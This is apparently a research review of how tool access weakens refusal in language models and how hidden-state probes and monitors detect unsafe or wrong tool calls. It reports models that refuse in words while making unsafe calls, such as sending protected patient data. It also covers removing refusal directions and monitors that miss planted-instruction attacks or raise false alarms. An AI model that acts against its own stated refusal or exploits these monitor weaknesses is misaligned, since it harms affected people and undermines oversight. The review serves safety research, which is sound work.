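Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared separate runs. They wrote 2,304 prompts on finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. The prompts come in matched triples: a chat version without tools, a version with five tools for the field, and a version with the same tools and added pressure. They checked each tool call against twenty fixed rules, covering problems such as protected data or a missing authorisation.

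Their main measure is how often a model made an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat. With ordinary tool prompts, the rate was between 10% and 52%. The last column of the table gives the same rate for requests the model had not refused in chat, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
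| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call when it refused in chat, though the difference was small in Qwen. This is weak evidence that the chat reply and the tool call come from one decision, because two separate decisions would also agree more often on blatantly harmful requests. Command R's rate is low partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

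Gupta and colleagues also show two cases in which Gemma 3 27B refused and made the call in the same turn. In one, it declined to fetch a patient's restricted record, then called the record tool with protected data included. In the other, it wrote that it was only demonstrating a call and would not execute it, but the software logged a real call. The model may have meant this call as an illustration, in which case the mismatch arose when the software parsed the text, after any decision in the network.

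Even a clear contradiction within one turn does not show that the network makes two decisions, because the model writes the refusal and the call at different tokens and a single variable can change in between. Cartagena and Teixeira propose a "dual pathway hypothesis" that text and tool calls come from partly separate processes and that safety training has mostly shaped the text. They say only a study of the network's internals could confirm it.

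One of their arguments for the hypothesis doesn't work. They suggest that the safety reminder affected text more readily than calls, but they cite a comparison between runs with and without software that blocks forbidden calls. In their comparison of prompts, the reminder reduced forbidden calls in all six models. In GPT-5.2, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%. The reminder is an instruction to check before calling any tool, so this result doesn't favour a shared decision either.

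### A refusal direction found in chat

Gupta and colleagues looked inside the network using a method that Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024. Arditi's group found that removing a single direction from a chat model's hidden states suppressed its refusals, and that adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The direction, $r$, is the mean hidden state for harmful requests minus the mean for benign ones, taken at the last prompt token in chats without tools.

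A hidden state's refusal activation is its projection on $r$, with $r$ scaled to length one. The labels describe the request, not what the model did. As a check, Gupta and colleagues computed a second direction from harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. The cosine between this direction and $r$ was between 0.69 and 0.86.

Refusal activation was lower with tools than without in every model except Llama. In all five models, lower activation predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. Some of this accuracy may come from the prompts, because a third of them contained a safety reminder, which reduced unsafe calls and could easily have raised the activation too. There was no text-only classifier to show how well the prompts alone predicted unsafe calls.

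To test whether the lower activation causes the unsafe calls, the researchers patched each tool run with the activation from the matching chat run. They also removed the direction and recorded the effects on refusals in chat and unsafe calls with tools. The table shows the results beside the cosine between $r$ and the same direction computed with tools present.

| Model | Cosine, chat and tool directions | Unsafe calls undone by patching | Chat refusals when direction removed | Unsafe calls when direction removed |
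|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 24% | 78% → 94% | 46% → 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.77 | 20% | 49% → 33% | 32.5% → 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 90% | 66% → 100% | output broke down |
| Command R 7B | 0.39 | 34% | 68% → 33% | 12% → 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.21 | 13% | 71% → 59% | 45% → 36% |

Gemma's 90% is based on few cases, because it made unsafe calls on only 13% of the prompts. In every model, most reversals occurred because the patched model made no call, and only 3% to 9% of unsafe calls became safe ones. When a patched model still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly controls whether the model acts, not how safely it acts.

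An agent that refuses a harmful request should make no tool call. But in Mistral and Llama, steering along the direction strongly enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also prevented 87% to 90% of benign ones. Weaker steering in Mistral cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of prompts without reducing benign tool use. The direction therefore seems to combine refusal with a general tendency not to call tools.

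There is a more basic doubt about whether $r$ is a refusal direction in all these models. Removing a true refusal direction should barely change what a model writes in response to harmless requests. Arditi's group measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before removal, $p$, and after it, $p'$:

$$D=\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}$$

They accepted a direction only if $D$ averaged less than 0.1. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer with the largest distance between the two averages, which in every model was more than 80% of the way up the network. At those layers, only Command R's direction passes, with an average $D$ of 0.04. The others range from 0.25 in Mistral to 11.3 in Gemma, and in those two models no layer in the searched range passes.

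This changes how the cosines should be interpreted. The paper describes Qwen, Mistral and Gemma as models in which tools weaken a refusal signal along a shared direction, because their chat and tool directions are fairly parallel. But all three directions fail the check, and removing the direction from Qwen or Gemma increases refusals. Only Command R's direction passes. Removing it halves refusals in chat and raises unsafe calls from 12% to 18% of prompts, as expected if chat and tool calls share a signal. This is modest evidence, since the rise is about a dozen calls in 200 prompts, but it comes from a model whose chat and tool directions have a cosine of only 0.39.

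Besides having tools available, the tool runs use prompts that name particular tools, while the chat prompts do not mention tools at all. Gupta and colleagues therefore say they cannot attribute the unsafe calls that remain after patching to tool access itself.

### The format of the tool list

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 400 harmful requests and wrote a benign version of each with as few changes as possible. They varied only the prompt around each request. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in a chat prompt and 3% in an agent prompt.

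They computed a refusal direction from chat prompts and measured how well it separated harmful from benign requests as they added parts of the agent prompt. The table gives the AUROC.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent role and instructions, no tool list | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
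| Full agent prompt, tools in a formal schema | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same, with tools in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| The same, with a schema of nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Most of the loss comes from the format of the tool list. Software usually presents tools in a schema, which is a nested, machine-readable format. Describing the same tools in plain text restores much of the separation, but replacing the words in the schema with nonsense restores little or none. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has taught models to associate schemas with taking action.

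They also computed the average change in the hidden state when the same tools appear as a schema instead of plain text. For harmful requests in Llama, this change pointed away from the refusal direction at every layer. Steering against this change shifted the model from harmful calls towards refusals. This is good evidence that the format pushes the model away from refusing, and it fits the idea that tools weaken a single signal.

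However, a weaker signal cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers fitted a new direction on Llama's agent prompts, it separated the requests with an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.740 for the chat direction. Refitting recovers about half of the loss, so that part of the apparent weakening in Llama is information that is still there but lies along a different direction.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

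So far, "refusal direction" has meant a contrast between harmful and benign requests. A model could recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it, just as it can carry information about whether it needs a tool without acting on that information. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish recognising harm from refusing in three chat models without tools.

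In a chat prompt, a few fixed tokens follow the user's text and mark the start of the model's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's text and at the last fixed token. The two positions differed for harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's text, the states for these requests were closest to those for other requests with the same harmfulness, but at the last fixed token they were closest to those for requests that the model had likewise answered or refused. Leaving out the fixed tokens reduced refusals of harmful requests from between 96% and 100% to between 59% and 85%, so refusal depends partly on them.

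They then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's text and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Steering along either could make a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also a word of refusal. Steering Qwen2 7B along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction left the answer as "No".

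This is causal evidence that the two directions do different things. It also suggests that the refusal direction may do little more than favour words such as "No" and "Sorry", much as an output direction favours a tool's name. Zhao and colleagues describe it as carrying surface-level signals. If so, it is unlikely to represent a decision that also controls tools.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of answering harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the end of the user's text hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues call this score the model's belief. It could instead reflect the topic of the request, which is the same however the model responds. However, the steering result shows that the model uses the harmfulness direction when someone asks it about harm.

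The cosine between the harm and refusal directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but the two directions came from different tokens. They are much closer when both come from the last prompt token, where Gupta and colleagues found cosines of 0.69 to 0.86. A monitor that reads only that token will have trouble telling recognition of harm from a decision to refuse.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight models responded to the same harmful requests under four conditions: ordinary chat, an agent-style system prompt, visible tools with an instruction to answer in prose, and an instruction to make the call. Between ordinary chat and the instruction to make the call, the refusal rate fell by 15.5 percentage points in Gemma 4 12B and by 84.4 in Llama 3.1 8B. The agent-style prompt alone had little effect.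 Making the tools visible, without an instruction to call them, accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall. A judge model scored the chat replies, but the other responses were scored by searching for the relevant calls.

Recognition of harm transferred between chat and tool prompts much better than refusal did. A harm direction from chat separated harmful from benign requests in tool prompts with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, and a direction from tool prompts did the same in chat with 0.73 to 0.94. Yet the two directions differed by more than noise can explain. The cosines between them were only 0.22 to 0.71, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 between directions from two halves of the same channel's data.

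Rodríguez and colleagues then compared requests with similar harm readings. The models refused almost regardless of the reading in chat, but only above a certain level when they had tools. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points between chat and tool use. They conclude that tools leave the recognition of harm largely intact but raise the threshold for refusal.

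A higher threshold and a weaker signal are harder to tell apart than this makes it sound. Suppose the model refuses in chat when a signal $s$ exceeds $b$. If tools subtract a constant $c$ from the signal, the condition becomes

$$s-c>b,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad s>b+c$$

No record of refusals could distinguish these explanations, but a separate measurement of the hidden states favours a threshold. Tools moved the hidden states along the harm direction no more than along random directions, so the change was not specific to harm. Because of this general shift, it is still uncertain what counts as an equal harm reading in the two channels.

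They also looked for neurons (individual units in the feed-forward parts) that contribute more to the harm reading in one channel than in the other. In all seven models with an ordinary architecture, disabling the neurons selected for a channel lowered that channel's harm reading more than disabling those selected for the other. I don't put much weight on this as evidence of separate decisions. The researchers chose the neurons for their contribution to the harm reading, so disabling them could be expected to lower it, even on new requests. They did not measure the effect on refusals or calls. A similar test on attention heads gave no consistent result.

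### Steering and training with refusals in words

If refusing in words and withholding a call depend on a common signal, changing the model's written refusals should also change its calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they computed a text-refusal direction by comparing refusals with compliant answers, all written without tools, and steered along it at the point where the model chooses whether to call. Second, they fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 benign instructions paired with ordinary answers. The training examples contained no tools, and the test requests were new.

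The table gives the change in the calling rate, in percentage points, after subtracting the effect of a random direction of the same strength. It also gives the rate of calls on harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The last column shows whether the fine-tuned model would still call the tool to summarise a page.

| Model | Calls with a written refusal | Effect of steering on calls | Harmful requests with a call, before → after training | Benign requests with a call, after training |
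|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 46.6% | −71.4 | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 44.0% | −33.3 | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | −5.8 | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.2% | +11.9 | 69.6% → 99.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.7% | unclear | 64.2% → 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 27.5% | unclear | 44.3% → 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | unclear | 7.8% → 0% | 0% |

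Steering is uninformative in three models. In Llama 3.2 3B and Granite, the random direction had already pushed the calling rate to its limit, and Mistral 7B made too few calls to begin with. The researchers also chose the steering strength separately for each model, so effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

Training on written refusals reduced harmful calls by 19.6 to 61.5 points in the three models that kept nearly all their benign calls. The other four results are hard to interpret because Llama 3.2 3B lost about a fifth of its benign calls, Granite and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool altogether, and Qwen kept repeating the same call tokens. Nawal and colleagues treat the experiment as a pilot because they used one training recipe and one random seed.

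Among the three successful models, both steering and training have the largest effect in Mistral Nemo, followed by Hermes 3 and then Llama 3.1 8B. The two orders would match by chance one time in six, so this is only suggestive. Hermes 3 is a retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the link between refusing and calling may depend more on a model's later training than on its architecture or original training data.

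Mistral Nemo and Hermes 3, the two models with the strongest link between text refusal and tool calls, also contradict themselves most often. They wrote a refusal with 44% to 47% of their harmful calls, yet steering their text-refusal direction prevented many calls. The rate of contradictions therefore does not reliably show whether text and tool calls share a signal. A shared signal could be strong enough to produce a written refusal but too weak to stop the call.

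The effect may be limited to the choice between the call marker and the first word of a reply. Training or steering a model to begin with "I'm sorry" could prevent some calls without changing any earlier decision. The trained models still make benign calls, which shows that they distinguish between requests but not where in the network they do so. In addition to the comparison with an output direction, it would be useful to force the trained model to begin with the call marker and check whether it then abandons the call. Experiments that compare training on different channels could investigate why text-only training affects another channel at all.

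### One weakened signal or separate decisions?

The evidence for a shared signal is strongest in Mistral Nemo and Hermes 3, where a direction found in text has a large effect on tool calls, and in Command R, where the chat direction works for both text and tool calls. Pan and colleagues give a plausible explanation of how tools weaken such a signal, but their closest analysis covers only one Llama model.

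Results from the Llama 3.1 models mostly suggest that refusing in words and withholding a tool call are partly separate decisions. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the chat and tool directions have a cosine of 0.21 in one study and 0.26 in the other, tools do not lower the refusal activation, and restoring that activation to its chat value undoes only 13% of unsafe calls. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the cosine is 0.22, and steering along the text-refusal direction changes the call rate by less than six points. The two decisions are still somewhat linked in the smaller model, since training it on written refusals reduced its harmful calls by almost twenty points.

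The Qwen models don't fit either account well. Their chat and tool directions are moderately aligned, with cosines from 0.54 to 0.74, and tools lower the activation. But in Qwen2.5-7B, steering towards refusal in text increased calls. In Qwen3-14B, removing the supposed refusal direction made the model refuse more in chat and call less with tools. Both changes were towards refusal, so the two channels may share something, but not the signal the researchers were looking for. Gemma 3 27B's cosine and patching result suggest a shared signal, but both used a direction that failed the admissibility check. The newer Gemma 4 models have cosines of only 0.22 and 0.25.

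More of the results fit a position between the two readings, in which the models recognise harm in largely the same way in chat and when using tools, but the step from recognition to refusal differs. A monitor that detects harm in chat would then work fairly well for tool use too, but it would detect only that a request is harmful, not whether the model is about to carry it out.

All these studies compare text with tools as a group. Nawal and colleagues had only one tool, and Gupta and colleagues pooled their twenty. Nobody in these studies fitted a refusal direction on one tool, such as a payment service, and then tested whether that direction could predict or prevent harmful calls to another.

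## Detecting wrong or risky calls with tools the probe has not seen

The direct way to test whether a monitor works on a new tool is to score it on a tool left out of its training data. Researchers who build probes for wrong or risky calls have mostly held out other things, such as requests or kinds of error. Two groups tested a trained probe on a different set of tools, but neither got a convincing result.

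### Errors in a finished call

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, used hidden states to detect wrong tool choices, malformed arguments and cases where a model makes up a result instead of calling the tool. Their best accuracy was 86.4%, which is hard to judge without the model's error rate, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would be 90% accurate if 90% of the model's calls were correct.

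*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* extended this work from three models to eighteen and reported AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common errors are. Each model answered 750 BFCL requests, and the benchmark's checker sorted the calls into correct ones and six kinds of error. After dropping the weakest models, the researchers trained a logistic probe at every fifth layer on 70% of each model's calls and tested it on the rest. Most models reached an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. Scores were about 0.06 higher in models with 70 billion parameters than in those with about 8 billion.

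These probes read a call that the model has already written, so they can't show a decision made before that, however well they transfer to new tools. As a last check before the software runs the call, they would raise many false alarms. When set to catch 90% of the wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of the correct ones in the largest models and 50% to 60% in the smaller ones. If one call in ten is wrong, roughly three in four alarms would be false even in the largest models.

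The researchers also tested probes on kinds of error left out of training. They trained probes on wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors, then tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong data types. AUROC stayed above 0.75 for many models, and the same was true when they swapped the two groups. They take this as a sign that the probes pick up a general notion of an incorrect call.

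The programming language might explain much of this result. Of the 750 requests, 600 use Python functions, 100 Java and 50 JavaScript. Llama 3.3 70B got about 96% of the Python calls right, but only 58% of the Java calls and 76% of the JavaScript calls. Going by the published accuracies, a rule that flags every Java or JavaScript call would have an AUROC of 0.77 for this model and 0.78 for Qwen3-8B. The rule would also transfer from one kind of error to another if both kinds were concentrated in those languages. The results support a claim about new requests from the same benchmark, but the AUROC within a single language would be much more informative about the broader claim.

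### A warning before the tool's name

Wu and colleagues found a warning sign that comes earlier and needs no examples of errors. They compare a request's hidden state $h$ with the tool vectors, which are averages over a few example requests per tool, and take the gap between the two highest similarities:

$$g=\cos(h,\bar h_{\text{closest}})-\cos(h,\bar h_{\text{second closest}})$$

A small gap means the request lies almost as close to one tool as to another, and such requests led to more errors. The table compares how well the gap and two measures from the model's output probabilities ranked wrong calls on BFCL. The first-token margin compares the probabilities of the first tokens in the two best candidates' names. The full-name margin compares the summed log-probabilities of the whole names.

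| Model | Wrong calls | Gap between tool vectors | First-token margin | Full-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The gap clearly beat the first-token margin in three models. It did not clearly beat the full-name margin in any, so the hidden state may give no warning beyond what the output probabilities give. But the gap is faster to compute. It added less than a tenth of a millisecond, whereas scoring every name took more than twice as long as processing the prompt. The scores are imprecise because there were so few errors. For Gemma 3 12B, the interval runs from 0.64 to 0.90.

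Each new tool still needs its own vector, but whoever adds the tool could write the two or three example requests in a few minutes. For a growing tool list, that may be more practical than a probe that needs labelled errors.

### Need and risk on a different benchmark

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, came closer to testing whether probes can detect wrong or risky calls with unseen tools. They trained probes on one dataset and applied them to another with different tools, without retraining the probes or adjusting the threshold.

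Their probes read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers because many respond to a recognisable theme, such as passwords.

To train the probes, the researchers fed multi-step agent runs from Nvidia's Nemotron function-calling dataset to gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 27B. At each step, they averaged the hidden states of the last 32 tokens before the action. The Tool-Need probe predicts whether the dataset's reference solution calls a tool next. The Tool-Risk probe classifies the next call as low risk (looking something up), medium risk (making limited changes, such as writing a file) or high risk (logging in, sending messages or running commands).

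The table compares each probe's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer, calculated from the published counts and error rates.

| Probe and test data | gpt-oss-20b | Always the same answer | Gemma 3 27B | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Need, Nemotron | 75.3% | 52% | 71.4% | 51% |
| Tool-Need, BFCL | 87.7% | 88% | 77.7% | 88% |
| Tool-Risk, Nemotron | 90.3% | 89% | 88.5% | 87% |
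| Tool-Risk, BFCL | 46.6% | not published | 43.7% | not published |

About 88% of the BFCL steps need a tool, so a monitor that always answered "needed" would match the gpt-oss probe and beat the Gemma probe by ten points. Tatsat and Shater take the 87.7% accuracy as a sign that the need signal transfers to a new benchmark. It may well transfer, but these accuracies can't show it. The need probe by Sun and colleagues is better evidence, because its AUROC was above chance on six new benchmarks, and always giving the same answer would only produce a chance-level AUROC.

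On Nemotron, the Tool-Need probe carries information, but it seems to detect what the task requires rather than the model's decision to call a tool. gpt-oss-20b failed to call a tool on about a third of the steps where the reference solution called one. The probe flagged about 75% of these missed calls, close to its 74% hit rate on tool-requiring steps overall. If it were detecting the model's decision, it should have flagged far fewer of them. The probe is still useful for catching omitted calls.

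On Nemotron, the Tool-Risk probe is less than two points more accurate than always answering "low", but that margin understates its usefulness. The probe found 49 of 69 high-risk calls in gpt-oss-20b and 61 of 89 in Gemma, while always answering "low" finds none. On BFCL, its accuracy fell below 50%. In one BFCL episode about share trading, it rated all five steps as high risk. The first step placed an order, which is high risk under the researchers' scheme, but two others only looked up the order and the account.

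This is what one would expect if the probe detects the subject of the conversation rather than the consequences of the next call. The most predictive features in Gemma also suggest this, since they respond to passwords, logins and accounts. The labels came from keywords for groups of tools, and only 21 of 968 tools counted as high risk, so a probe could score well by recognising a few kinds of conversation. Choo and colleagues' probe, which detects requests to change something in the world, performed well despite misleading wording and is a more promising starting point for a general risk monitor.

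To find out which features mattered, Tatsat and Shater set some of them to zero. Removing ten features changed the Tool-Need probe's output on four of ten steps in gpt-oss-20b, while removing 200 changed it on one of ten in Gemma. They removed the features only from the probe's input, not from the running model, so the model's call could not have changed. Sun and Kazakov cite this ablation as a causal effect on tool selection, but Tatsat and Shater leave testing for such an effect to future work.

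The autoencoder also reduces accuracy. Probes on the ordinary hidden states reached 81% to 82% for need and 94% to 96% for risk on Nemotron. On BFCL, they scored 82% to 85% for need, still below the score from always giving the same answer, and about 52% for risk.

### Which call supplies which

A monitor could also track how calls depend on each other. If an agent looks up a customer and then uses the returned number to fetch an order, the second call depends on the first. Sun and Kazakov trained their edge probe to detect such links in Qwen3-32B, which they ran as a customer-service agent on the retail version of τ-bench. They counted a link whenever at least four consecutive characters of one call's output reappeared in a later call's arguments, and found 286 links among 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 conversations.

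The probe reads the hidden states just after both calls, so it too reads them after the tool has been chosen. Its AUROC was 0.869, against 0.792 for a classifier that saw only the order of the calls. Among pairs of calls with the same two tool names, the probe had an AUROC of 0.774, so it detects more than the identity of the tools. Part of its lead over the classifier could still come from recognising which tools usually follow each other.

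Sun and Kazakov then tested whether the probe tracks the structure of the links or the particular values that pass along them. They report that changing an identifier in a tool's response had a negligible effect ($d=0.06$, where $d$ is the average change divided by its spread), while replacing the whole response with an empty one had a large effect ($d=0.87$).

The first number is the change in how far the decoded links were from the correct ones, and the second is how far the decoded links moved from those in the undisturbed run. On the first measure, the empty response had no effect either ($d=0.00$). Only 32 of the 120 changed identifiers were ones that a later call was supposed to use.

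The replication on a second benchmark, ComplexFuncBench, is more convincing. Sun and Kazakov replayed 185 recorded conversations with the later calls fixed, so the agent could not change its plan. Swapping a value left the decoded links almost unchanged ($d=0.02$), while emptying a response changed them considerably ($d=0.70$). However, emptying a response is a much bigger disturbance than swapping a value. And if the later arguments stayed the same, the swapped value no longer matched them, so the probe was still decoding a link that no longer existed by the researchers' own definition. A monitor built this way might track the order of steps in a payment process correctly but fail to detect that the money was going to the wrong account.

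For the main score, Sun and Kazakov tested the probe on held-out conversations, but these used the same retail tools as the training conversations. They got similar results on other benchmarks, with AUROCs from 0.85 on ComplexFuncBench to 0.96 on BFCL, but fitted a new probe for each. This supports the claim that links between calls are readable in many settings, but not that one probe can read them everywhere. In the only direct test of transfer, the retail probe had an AUROC of 0.668 on the airline version of τ-bench. That test had only 14 links in 16 conversations, and its 95% interval of 0.272 to 0.903 is consistent with anything from excellent transfer to a reversed signal.

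There is also no sign yet that the agent uses the information the probe reads. When Sun and Kazakov patched in hidden states from a conversation with a different link, the probe's reading at a later call shifted slightly, but the agent's next call never changed. The same happened in Llama 3.3 70B.

### Ordinary training data, hostile conditions

New tools can also bring new dangers, because their results may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs and tested them under three kinds of attack. The probes read the last prompt token before the call. Both training and testing used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tools. Bhandari and Lingthep held out tasks and attacks, but the same tools appeared in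 training and testing.

They compared the probes with the average entropy of the call's tokens, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy ranked the errors better in all twelve combinations of model and condition, including those without an attack. For Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary runs, entropy's AUROC was 0.80 and the probe's was 0.62. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-14B under a condition called system override, entropy's AUROC was 0.76 and the probe's was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Only the comparisons in that case were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

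The probes were at a disadvantage against entropy. They had only about a thousand training examples across three models, and Bhandari and Lingthep mostly fitted a separate probe for each step of a task. The probes also used the last layer, although *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* found that error probes perform best at earlier layers. Entropy was computed from the finished call, which the probes could not see. Even so, anyone who proposes a probe for new tools should compare it with entropy, which needs no training and works on a new tool from the first call.

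Checking the written call may work even better where someone can state what is forbidden. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), an activation probe distinguished unsafe calls from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.736 on 280 AgentDojo office cases. At the threshold that caught 90% of unsafe cases, it also flagged 56% of safe ones. A rule-based check made no mistakes, which was true by definition because it had access to the call that determined the label. A deployed check would have the same access. However, someone has to write rules for each new tool.

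### From a ranking to an alarm

AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks cases, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still perform badly at the threshold an operator chooses. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B attempt each AgentDojo case ten times and predicted, just after the model had read a planted instruction, whether it would carry that instruction out. One monitor ranked the attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the model obeyed at least once.

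Thresholds also failed to carry over from one set of tasks to another. For two other monitors that used hidden states, thresholds set for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. At the 5% setting, every correct detection came from the Slack tools, so the overall detection rate hid the fact that nothing was caught with the other tools. A monitor that used only the visible text, tool information and a larger model's forecasts did about as well as the monitors that used hidden states.

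Repeated attempts make false alarms add up. If a harmless attempt sets off an alarm with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

which is 40% for ten attempts at 5% each.

Gao also works out how many harmless cases an operator needs before setting a threshold at all. Suppose the operator collects $m$ independent harmless cases and puts the threshold at the highest score among them. The true false-alarm rate will exceed 5% only if all $m$ scores happen to fall below the level that the top 5% of harmless cases exceed, which has a probability of $0.95^m$. To keep that risk under 5%, the operator needs

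$$m\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

or 59 cases. In a second experiment, on a simulated customer-management website, Gao had 23. The probe's AUROC was 0.87, but no threshold met the requirement, even for a 10% false-alarm rate. If a new tool shifts the scores, the operator needs another 59 harmless tasks with that tool, even when the probe itself transfers perfectly.

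## The same idea expressed in different languages and tasks

Languages, like tools, can serve as output channels. An experimenter can have a model give the same answer in French and in Chinese, which changes the words but keeps the content fixed. Tools seldom allow this, because a payment and an email do different things. Using several languages also makes it harder for a test to succeed by recognising particular words, since "grand" and 大, the French and Chinese for "big", share no characters.

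### Copying the concept or the language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave models short translation exercises. Each prompt contained five translated words and then a sixth to translate. For example, if the prompt ended with `English: "cloud" - Français: "`, the model should continue with "nuage".

In the main experiment, one prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and another asked for "lemon" from French to Chinese. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of the book prompt into the run on the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, and checked which word became most likely. The prompts differ in both concept and output language, so there are four possible answers. Three of these appeared, each when the state was copied at a different depth in the model.

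| Layer patched (0 to 31) | Answer the model favoured |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | lemon, in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | lemon, in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | book, in Italian |

In the first twelve layers, the state at the last token holds nothing specific to the exercise, so replacing it changes nothing. Replacing it with states from nonsense prompts with the same layout also did no harm. From layer 12, the state includes the output language, so the patch changes Chinese to Italian, but the model still retrieves "lemon" from the earlier tokens afterwards. From layer 17, the state also includes the concept, so the patch replaces both language and concept.

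At this position, the output language appears about five layers before the concept, so the model does not determine the concept first and then the language. The concept is present earlier at another position, the word to be translated.

To get the fourth answer, "book" in Chinese, Dumas and colleagues patched the hidden state at that word instead, from a chosen layer up to the last. This worked as long as they started at layer 15 or earlier. In later layers, the last token no longer takes information from that word.

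This result still fits two accounts. The model may have one code for "book" that every language uses, or it may have a German "book", a French "book" and so on, with a separate routine for translating each pair of languages. To tell these apart, the researchers averaged the hidden states for "book" over $k=5$ prompts in different languages. On the first account, each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, so the average is

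$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}h_i=z_{\text{book}}+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\text{language }i}$$

and the concept survives intact. On the second account, the average should be a muddle of five language-specific codes. The averaged state in fact made the right Chinese word more likely than a state from a single prompt did. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages brought no gain, so the variety of languages must have helped.

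This resembles a test on a left-out tool because the model was translating from French, which was not among the five input languages. But those five included Chinese, the language it was translating into, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model had to write. Copying that word could explain part of the gain.

Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by patching averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition. Llama 2 7B wrote English definitions of the patched-in concept, although the average included no English prompts. These definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when given the English word, or closer. The results were similar whether the states came from translation prompts or definition prompts, so the model seems to use the same code for both tasks as well as for several languages.

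The gain from averaging also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The order of events was less consistent across models. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, the stage at which only the language changes was less distinct, which suggests that these models determine language and concept closer to the same time. Dumas and colleagues also cite work by Fierro and colleagues on recalling facts, which found the opposite order for concept and language.

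The concepts were all easy and came from a list of 200 words that can be drawn as pictures. Culturally specific knowledge may have no counterpart in another language, as MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* points out, and a model might need to process it separately.

### An antonym in three languages

Patching a whole hidden state doesn't show which parts of it matter. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts that matter in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to approximate Haiku's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. They traced which features contributed to an answer and then changed those features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as predicted.

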